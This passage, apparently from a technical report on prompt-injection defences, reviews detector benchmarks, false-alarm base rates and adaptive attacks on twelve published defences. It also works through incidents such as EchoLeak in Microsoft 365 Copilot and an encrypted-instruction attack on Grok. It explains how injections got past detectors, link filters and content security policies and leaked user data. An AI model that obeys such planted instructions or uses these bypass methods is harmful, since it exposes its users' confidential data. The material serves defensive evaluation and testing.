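| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data, which includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, explains much of the difference. Those inputs contained none of BIPIA's test attacks, so PIGuard's developers followed normal practice. But the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA when it judged PIGuard effective against indirect injection in its 2025 comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*

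Liu could also separate the effect of an attack's wording from the effect of the text around it. PIGuard had been trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, scored highest on both agent benchmarks in Liu's audit, although its training data shared no attack text with either. The audit could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrased ones.

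### Conversations flattened into plain text

Many detectors accept only a single block of text. To test Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 2, Fomin joined the messages in each conversation, with a label such as "user" before each one. These labels are ordinary text that a stranger could also type into an email, so a detector has no reliable way to tell whether a request to forward salary emails came from the user or from a stranger's email. Protect AI's detector caught 8% of the indirect injections in this test. Some of the misses may be due to the conversion, because the detector may never have trained on transcripts in that form.

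Sheltron, another detector in Liu's study, has a separate field for the source of a text. When Liu marked the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", the false-positive rate dropped from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo it dropped from 28.6% to 10.6%, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate also fell, from 30.3% to 20.1%. Scores from a benchmark that discards the source may therefore differ considerably from the detector's performance in deployment.

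### A million documents a day

Suppose a company's assistants read a million documents a day, 100 of which contain an injection, the same share as in the earlier email example. This company's detector is more accurate, catching 95% of injections and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless documents. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.005 × 999,900, or about 5,000, false ones. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is

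95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 85 hours to review the day's alarms. The same detector would score very well on most test sets, because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. The test set in *From Detection to Decision* (2026) has 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless items, and the same error rates would give a precision of 99.9% there.

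For half of its alarms to be real, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate fifty-fold, to about 0.01%, without catching fewer attacks. Existing detectors miss many attacks even at false-positive rates well above that. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors at a rate of 0.1%. The paper's own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, and the first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. With the better detector, the company would have about 1,000 false alarms and 65 true ones a day, and 35 injections would get through.

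Real injections may be much rarer than one in 10,000. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, only about one in 17,500 of the example detector's alarms would be real. The search missed any attacks written in plain view, and a company that attackers target could receive many more.

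The right threshold therefore depends on the traffic and on what happens after an alarm. Goehausen and Sousa chose a 1% limit because they judged that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate, but for this company 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. If a person must review every alarm, the threshold has to be very strict. It can be looser if the alarm only adds a warning to the text, as in Claude Code. *From Detection to Decision* replaces the single threshold with three bands, passing low scores, blocking high scores and sending those in between to a second reviewer.

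When a detector blocks automatically, the share of harmless tasks it stops can be much higher than its false-positive rate per document. For example, if an agent reads 20 documents per task and any false alarm stops the task, a 0.5% false-positive rate would stop nearly 10% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.995^20).

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

False alarms are more common on harmless text that contains words typical of injections. Li and Liu looked for words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. The first Prompt Guard passed fewer than 1% of these sentences as harmless, Protect AI's second version passed 57%, and PIGuard passed 87%. These scores should be read alongside detection rates, because a detector that never flagged anything would pass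 every sentence. Llama Guard 3 passed 99.7% but caught only 28.3% of attacks in the same study.

PIGuard's developers had trained it against this fault. They fed an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch, which raised the share of sentences it passed from 64% to 87%.

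But the retraining didn't make PIGuard safe to use on tool outputs. In one of Liu's banking tasks, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a short tool message that confirmed a password change and contained no instruction. Protect AI's second version wrongly flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench outputs, so a developer who tested it only on prose would have expected very few blocked tasks.

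Harmless requests involving code can also trigger false alarms. In Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of them. All seven prompts blocked by the first two platforms were requests to review code. The third also blocked 95 mathematics questions. The second and third platforms blocked 91% and 92% of 123 jailbreak prompts, so the third platform's extra false alarms came with very little extra protection.

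Security writing is hard for detectors to classify because it often quotes real attacks. Nakibly and Babo first searched GitHub for typical injection phrases, before deciding to look for hidden text instead. Of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering, 116 were false positives, including 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions and 12 tests of injection detectors and similar software. Technical manuals pose a similar problem because they are full of commands. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language.

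### Regression checks and matched comparisons

A labelled test works well as a regression check. If the texts and labels stay the same and the score changes, the cause must be the detector, its threshold or how the application prepares the text. When Liu changed only the preparation, by removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold. If a software update put the field names back, rerunning the test would show the false-positive rate rising again.

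Labelled tests can also compare detectors fairly if each one is set to the same false-positive rate. The developer collects harmless documents from the product's own traffic, uses some to set each detector's threshold, and uses the rest to check whether the false-positive rate holds on new documents, which it may not. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of injections in AI search, chose a threshold that wrongly quarantined 0.498% of harmless results, within its 0.5% limit, but warns that the limit is not guaranteed on new samples. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a detector of risky conversations, with a threshold set on one benchmark, flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample.

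False-positive results seem to carry over between benchmarks better than detection results do. In Liu's study, detectors that over-flagged on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but the two benchmarks' rankings by attacks caught showed no significant agreement. A developer can therefore rule out an overcautious detector with fairly little effort, but choosing among the rest requires testing them on attacks planted in the kinds of documents the product handles. Even then, the detection rate is an upper limit, because attackers who adapt to a detector get past it more often than fixed attacks do.

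The comparison includes too few harmless documents to establish a very low false-positive rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but at 95% confidence that rules out only rates above about 0.9%, or 9,000 false alarms per million harmless documents. A developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless documents with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

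## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who adapt

Developers usually test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using attacks that other people wrote for other systems. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, reported testing twelve published defences with attackers who studied each defence and repeatedly revised their attacks to get past it. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

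The same thing had already happened in image recognition. For years, researchers published defences against adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them), and others broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. The team argues that language-model defences are now tested less well than image-recognition defences were a decade ago. Developers either rerun a fixed list of old attacks or apply a generic attack program on a small budget, without adjusting it to the defence.

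### The defences and the attackers

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Three others retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop injections. These six defences act through the model, so they are not guardrails in the strict sense.

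Four of the twelve defences are detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard, and Model Armor, a proprietary Google product. The last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an injection if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the planted text probably caused it, because the second run did not include the user's request.

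The team left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the design of those defences would have made attacks fail in most of the test scenarios.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and updates its method before proposing more. The team used four kinds of attacker:

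- A gradient-based attacker uses white-box access to choose changes of wording. The team found this unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that gets five tries per session. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever scored well across many sessions.
- A search attacker keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite them. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
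- Human attackers took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Scoring is the hardest step to design. Success or failure alone gives the search attacker little information, so the team also gave it the target's written responses and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. These scores can also be misleading. Against StruQ, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence, so the team checked the attacks by hand.

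In AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks got past Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the search attacker succeeded in over 95% of scenarios against each. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected the model to a different task about as well as it would have with no defence. The team used different attackers and benchmarks for different defences, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

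### Four detectors under attack

For the detectors, the search attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try. The table gives attack success per scenario. The first four columns of figures are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
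|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It stopped every fixed attack but failed in 71% of scenarios against attackers who adapted. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so running that test on this agent would have given a developer little reason to trust them.

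The detectors did make attacks take more queries. The median rose from 13 with no detector to 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack never succeeded, PIGuard and Model Armor also noticeably lowered the search attacker's success. Protect AI's 81% is worse than the result with no detector, probably because the team had dropped some attack goals from that row.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to how the injections were worded. Many successful ones presented the attacker's goal as a routine procedure, or as a step the assistant had to complete before it could answer, and contained no threat or demand to ignore the user. In the office assistant's mailbox, the equivalent might be a note saying that company policy requires a copy of every booking to be sent to a certain address. Real companies send notes like that, so a detector strict enough to flag this one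 would also flag a lot of ordinary mail. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard already cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The team reports that its attacks still got through when it combined several guardrails, though it gives no separate success rate for the combinations. If four detectors each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would pass all four. But three of the four detectors tested are similar small classifiers trained on similar kinds of data, so they probably miss many of the same texts. An adaptive attacker can also discard every candidate that any detector flags and keep revising the rest. The team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

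### People and automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest. They wrote injections for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks and beat all of them. After each submission they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was active.

The team compared people with the search attacker on the 29 scenarios both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Results varied a lot between searches, so several runs would probably have succeeded in more scenarios. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

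Success rates per submission give a very different impression. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions worked against MELON, compared with 11.1% without the defence, but some attacks still succeeded. These rates can also make a defence look worse than it is. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked when Prompt Guard was active and 9.3% when it was not, though the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded shorter attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept resubmitting trimmed versions, and this may have happened more often in some challenges than in others.

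A later contest run by the security company Gray Swan had a similar outcome on a larger scale. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack against each. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.)

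Human attackers may no longer outperform automated ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from Google DeepMind, reports that attacks from the Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, while a group of cooperating AI agents beat Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios. However, the contest attacks were written for earlier models, so the comparison doesn't show how well skilled people would do if they attacked Argon directly. The two tests also used different goals. The agents only had to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task, often a harmless one, which a model may resist less strongly than an obvious theft.

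### The gap in other tests

The US AI Safety Institute had measured a similar gap in January 2025, on a model rather than a separate guardrail. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The red team then developed new attacks on a sample of office tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had held back. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and chat environments, though they weren't designed for those.

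The institute also repeated attacks with five different goals, such as running a malicious script or emailing out the user's files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. In about a fifth of cases, all 25 attempts failed, so difficulty varied widely between cases, which the single-attempt average didn't show.

More recent work has found a smaller gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

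These averages are not directly comparable. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, and chose those 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

A fairer test compares the defended and undefended models on the same 40 cases. On Qwen3-4B, the PIGuard detector reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. Its apparent benefit on that model disappeared against six adaptive attacks, which succeeded 33.8% of the time on average with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence.

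The lower figures do not show that defences had improved since 2025, because the attack was also less successful against a model with no defence. The study by He and colleagues included a search attack modelled on the one in the twelve-defence study. It succeeded in only 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B, whereas the original succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the newer attack was weaker, or the small model sometimes could not carry out the attacker's task.

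### How much the attacker needs to know

The twelve-defence study gave its attackers advantages a real one might lack. A stranger who emails the office assistant would not normally see a detector's confidence score or get 800 tries at the same request. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call the study a valuable worst-case test, but say that people often helped to generate its attacks, which makes it hard to repeat or scale up.

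The usual reply comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because enemies eventually find out. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail as soon as someone publishes its design or learns it by trial and error.

An attacker's ignorance of the defence may offer little protection. Against MELON, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without being told about the defence. By chance, it found some texts that triggered the malicious tool call only in the run with the user's real request. When the team gave it the details of MELON, it soon produced instructions that applied only in that run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

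Ma and colleagues tested the objection more directly with an attacker that knew neither the defence nor the user's exact request. It learned only how many of several user requests led the agent to carry out the planted instruction. They consider this realistic because, for example, a thief who plants a payment instruction can count the payments that arrive. The attack ran for six rounds, and after each one a language model analysed the results and wrote a new version of the attack.

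On GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28% with the adaptive one. Against Protect AI's detector, it rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard still kept the success rate to 4.6%. The attacker's feedback and budget therefore matter a great deal, but some attacks still succeeded with most of both removed.

Success also depended on what the user had asked for. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user spelled out the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as complete every item on a to-do list. An injection in such a list can look like one more item rather than an attack.

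Hiding information from the attacker helps somewhat, but a stronger attacker made a bigger difference in Google DeepMind's tests, which switched off all external filters. When the attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and had 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target resisted in 61% of scenarios if the attacker could read the target's reasoning and in 73% if it could not. When the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon, with the reasoning still hidden, the same target resisted in 34%.

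Attackers can also practise on their own copies of some detectors, since anyone can download three of the four in the twelve-defence study. Even practice on a different target can help. The US institute's attacks worked on tasks the red team had not practised on, and in the later Gray Swan contest, attacks that succeeded on the more robust models often also worked on weaker ones.

The objection is still right that success in 90% of scenarios within 800 queries does not mean 90% of malicious emails will work. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences were as robust as claimed and did not try to measure how hard each one was to break. To forecast how often real attacks will succeed, a developer would have to test with the same access and budget as the expected attackers.

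### Defences that passed an adaptive test

Some developers have reported good results against adaptive attackers. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that asks a general-purpose language model to find injected instructions and remove them before the agent reads the text. The paper reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the guard, an adaptive attack succeeded 0.34% of the time, compared with 37% for the same attack texts with no defence.

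The test was fairly weak. Shi and colleagues used a single automated tool, a fuzzer, which mutates attack templates and keeps those that score well, and they evaluated only its five best templates. The best templates it developed against undefended agents succeeded against those agents in 70% of cases. Those it developed against PromptArmor succeeded in only 37% even with the defence removed, because optimising them to get past the guard had made them much less able to hijack the agent.

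Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) retested PromptArmor in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, with an attacker that used a language model to rewrite each injection repeatedly. On AgentDojo, this attacker succeeded in about 66% of cases with Qwen3-32B as the guard and 67% with gpt-oss-20B, compared with 72% and 73% without a defence.

Kang and colleagues, who ran this retest, were promoting a rival defence and used smaller guard models than GPT-4.1. Even fixed attacks succeeded in 26% of cases against their version of PromptArmor with Qwen3-32B, but Shi and colleagues had reported that the same guard model missed almost none, so the retest may have used a weaker implementation. It remains unclear how well PromptArmor would resist a strong attacker if it used a strong guard model.

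He and colleagues reported better results for RETA, their method of retraining the model. They first trained an attacker that earned extra reward for finding new kinds of injection, then trained the model on the attacks it found. The model also learned to check whether each action followed from the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than three of the 40 cases (7.5%). Testing with six attacks gives stronger evidence than testing with a single fuzzer, but the developers tested their own defence on a small set of cases. The same search attack had also been far from fully effective against the undefended model.

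An attack may also fail because its search has nothing to guide it. *RAISED* (2026) ran an adaptive attack against its own retrained model, but the search received no signal that one candidate was better than another. The paper did not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness, and limited its claims to fixed attacks.

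## Microsoft 365 Copilot and later incidents: injections that passed deployed filters

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that one ordinary-looking email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. The group named the flaw EchoLeak, and it became public on June 11, 2025 under the vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-32711. Unlike the attacks on the twelve published defences, which took place in benchmarks with simulated mailboxes, EchoLeak affected a product in daily use.

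### What Copilot could read and send

Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's own data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the disclosure by the researchers who found the flaw, reports that Copilot searched the user's mailbox, stored files, Office documents, internal websites and Teams chats, and passed whatever seemed relevant to the model. Only employees could question Copilot, but anyone with an employee's email address could add text to that employee's mailbox by sending a message.

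Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that Copilot could not send email on its own. An attacker therefore needed another way to get data out, and could use a link or image in the answer Copilot showed the employee. When the user clicks a link or the page loads an image, the browser contacts an outside server, and the address it requests can contain data.

Microsoft had several protections in place. Its XPIA ("cross-prompt injection attack") classifier checked incoming content before the model read it. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. The browser enforced a content security policy that let the Copilot page load images only from approved domains. Copilot also cited its sources, which could alert an employee that an outside email had contributed to an answer.

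### How one email passed every check

Copilot first had to retrieve the email from the mailbox. The researchers wrote a long message covering many common office topics, so that part of it would match an ordinary question. They report that this worked for various topics but give no success rate.

The detector let the email through because its instructions appeared to address the human recipient. The text never mentioned AI or Copilot.

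The link filter recognised the usual link notation but missed others that Copilot also displayed as links. The researchers could get Copilot to show a link with confidential data in its address, but the employee still had to click on it. They removed that step by using an image, which a browser loads automatically.

The browser then blocked the image because the attacker's domain was not on the approved list. The researchers searched the listed domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without this condition. The browser sent the image request to Microsoft, which the list allowed, and Microsoft's server forwarded it to the attacker with the data in it.

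The email also included a request that the recipient not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list it as a source. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

The researchers solved these problems one at a time. The version with a link already worked if an employee clicked it, and the SharePoint version worked if an employee accepted the invitation. Each partial success showed them which check to work on next, so a fourth check may have added only one more round of work. The search would have been much harder if they had needed to get past all the checks at once before seeing any result.

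### The fix and the question of harm

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft's notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" but gives no details of the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, as well as embedded images, from incoming external content, and that Microsoft added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. They worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack. Aim Labs, which sells guardrails against this kind of attack, provided the account of how it worked, but Microsoft's notice confirms that the flaw existed and could disclose information.

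Nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited and, according to Ravia, confirmed that no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists exploitation as "none" in the official record, hosted by GCVE (2025). Outsiders can't check this thoroughly because an attack that hides its source leaves victims with little to report. The evidence must therefore come mainly from Microsoft's own logs.

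In the same record, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both considered the attack easy and the possible loss of confidential data serious. Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot and a limited ability to alter data.

Similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products, according to Willison's (2025) blog post on the disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. They are possible whenever a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Copilot's link filter shows that Microsoft had prepared for such attacks, but the filter did not cover every way of writing a link.

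EchoLeak and later incidents suggest four ways an injection can pass a filter. It can arrive through a channel the filter does not scan, seem harmless out of context, or change form between the filter's check and the model's action. The harm can also lie in an action or a request for data, which a filter for harmful content does not recognise.

### Channels that the filter does not read

The office assistant's detector might scan only the body of every email, while the assistant also reads attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, search results and its own stored notes. A stranger could then put the instruction to forward the salary emails in the description of a calendar invitation, and the detector would miss it however well it performs on emails. Microsoft (2025) warns that an injection can arrive in a plain text file, in the data a tool returns, or in images, audio or video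 if the model accepts them.

Some channels are hard to list because few people know they exist. In August 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw it called CoSnitch. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* reports that the researchers questioned Copilot until it revealed a hidden setting in its web addresses that made it run a prompt automatically. A prompt in a link takes the place of the user's request, so a detector that checks only documents would miss it.

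Expert Insights found that the flaw apparently affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer version. But Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentions an attack from the same week that used a secret input in the business version to steal a password from an inbox. That attack may have exploited the same flaw.

Documents can also spread an attack to other people, much like the mailbox worms that Greshake and colleagues warned about. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) reports an AI worm that spreads through Word, which its author disclosed after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. A test that stops once the assistant has written a document would miss the harm that follows when a colleague's assistant reads it.

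Before release, testers can look for channels the detector doesn't check by listing every source of text that reaches the model. They should take the list from the code, since the documentation may leave out a hidden setting. They then plant the same injection in each source and give the assistant an ordinary task, such as confirming a dinner booking. The injection should be crude, so that a detector that reads it will almost certainly flag it. If the assistant obeys an injected instruction to forward salary emails when it is in a calendar invitation but not when it is in an email, the detector probably does not cover the calendar.

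### Requests that read as harmless out of context

EchoLeak's email got past the detector in this way. Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. One reason is that developers have few good collections of real injections for training a detector, and attackers can vary the subject, tone and language endlessly.

The office manager might receive an email that appears to come from the restaurant and asks for the guests' names and phone numbers to complete the booking. Restaurants do ask for such details, so if the email is real, the assistant should probably help or at least ask the manager. But if a stranger sent it, the assistant would be giving away employees' personal details. As with the request to forward the salary emails, the assistant can't tell from the wording alone which case it is.

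The text can also mislead a language model that judges it, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their attack on Data Sentinel.

A labelled test set is poorly suited to finding this weakness because a labeller who sees only the restaurant's email also cannot reliably tell whether it is harmless or injected. If the labeller wrongly marks it as harmless, a detector that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

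A better test uses the same request, word for word, in two runs. In the first, the manager asks the assistant to send the guest list to a certain address. In the second, the manager asks about opening hours, and the request to send the list appears only in an outsider's email. The assistant should send the list only in the first run, and testers can check this in the outgoing messages. The paired runs also reveal over-blocking, because an assistant that blocks the attack by refusing to send the list in either run also fails to do what the manager asked.

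### Text that changes form after the check

EchoLeak's links got past the output filter because the filter treated their characters as ordinary text, while the display turned them into a working link or image.

*Zero-click Grok data theft*, published by the security company Adversa AI in August 2026, describes a more elaborate attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. A web page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. A filter that only reads text could not tell what the encrypted part meant, but Grok could run code, and it decrypted the instructions after the check was over. The model then received them as output from its own program, which Adversa AI's researchers believe it trusted more than text from a web page.

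The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. In the demonstration, Grok sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location and subscription type, and everything the user had typed in the conversation. It showed no warning and did not ask for confirmation.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on August 19. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to questions from The Register for the article *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

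The attack on Google's Gemini was a jailbreak, because the user supplied the encrypted text. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) and other reports covered it together with the Grok attack, which was of a different kind. The jailbreak got Gemini to explain how to build an incendiary weapon and to encrypt the answer, which hid the answer from the output classifier as well.

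Adversa AI did not report this to Google, because Google's vulnerability reporting programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the attack succeeded much less often on Gemini, but the researchers could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. They published no success rates for either product, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Adversa AI sells a security product that it says stops this attack.

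The data theft did not work on Gemini. Rony Utevsky, the lead researcher, told The Register that this was because the code Gemini runs has no access to outside websites. That restriction would still apply if every filter missed the injection.

Blocking all unreadable text would be a poor remedy because ordinary files and web pages can also contain encrypted data. Adversa AI recommends reviewing such text when it comes with instructions to decrypt it, but never blocking it automatically. Checking the decrypted result would help against this attack, but Utevsky thinks an attacker could also split an instruction into pieces that are meaningless separately and have the agent's code join them. The team has not demonstrated this.

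The office assistant has the same weakness if it can convert text from one form to another, for example by unpacking an attached archive, translating a foreign menu, reading the words in a photograph or running a short program. A detector that scans only the original email may never receive the converted text. Testers can list these conversions and, for each one, plant an instruction that becomes readable only afterwards. They then ask the assistant to handle the email as usual and check whether it carried out the instruction. Testing the detector directly on the converted text would not expose the gap, because the detector might flag the instruction when given it.

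### Harm that lies in an action

The harm in EchoLeak was that a company's information left the company, which a filter for dangerous subjects does not check for. The email contained no violent or illegal request, and Copilot's answer contained only the company's own information.

Even actions that look safe, such as an agent messaging its own user, can send data out. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) described a flaw in an agent that could send messages to its user's inbox without approval. These messages could contain external images, and opening such a message made the user's computer contact an outside server. An injection could use this to leak links that let anyone download the user's files.

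If the office assistant had the same permission, a rule that let it message only the manager would not have stopped the leak, because the data would have left when the manager opened the assistant's message.

Microsoft points out that if an outsider can see whether the assistant used a tool, an injection could reveal one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, if a stranger can see whether the assistant accepted a meeting, ten responses could distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, possible salaries, even though none would contain a salary figure.

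Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. It accepts that detectors will miss some injections, so it also blocks known ways of getting data out, whatever the model writes, and requires the user's approval for some actions. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

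A test for this kind of harm has to record actions and their effects. The testers can put an invented salary figure in the mailbox, plant an injection that asks for it, and have the manager's account make the dinner request. They check every message, tool call and network request for the figure, including requests from the manager's browser and the company's other servers. The recording should continue while someone opens the messages and files the assistant produced. A leak could also be a yes-or-no signal that doesn't contain the figure, so the testers need to repeat the run with a different figure and compare what an outsider could observe.

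### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A component test checks one guardrail at a time, while an end-to-end test runs the whole product from the incoming text to the final effect. Each of Copilot's guardrails might have done well in a component test. The detector could have flagged known injections, the link filter could have removed ordinary links, and the browser could have refused to load images from unapproved domains. The leak depended on the display accepting links that the filter did not recognise, and on an approved Microsoft service forwarding requests to an unapproved domain.

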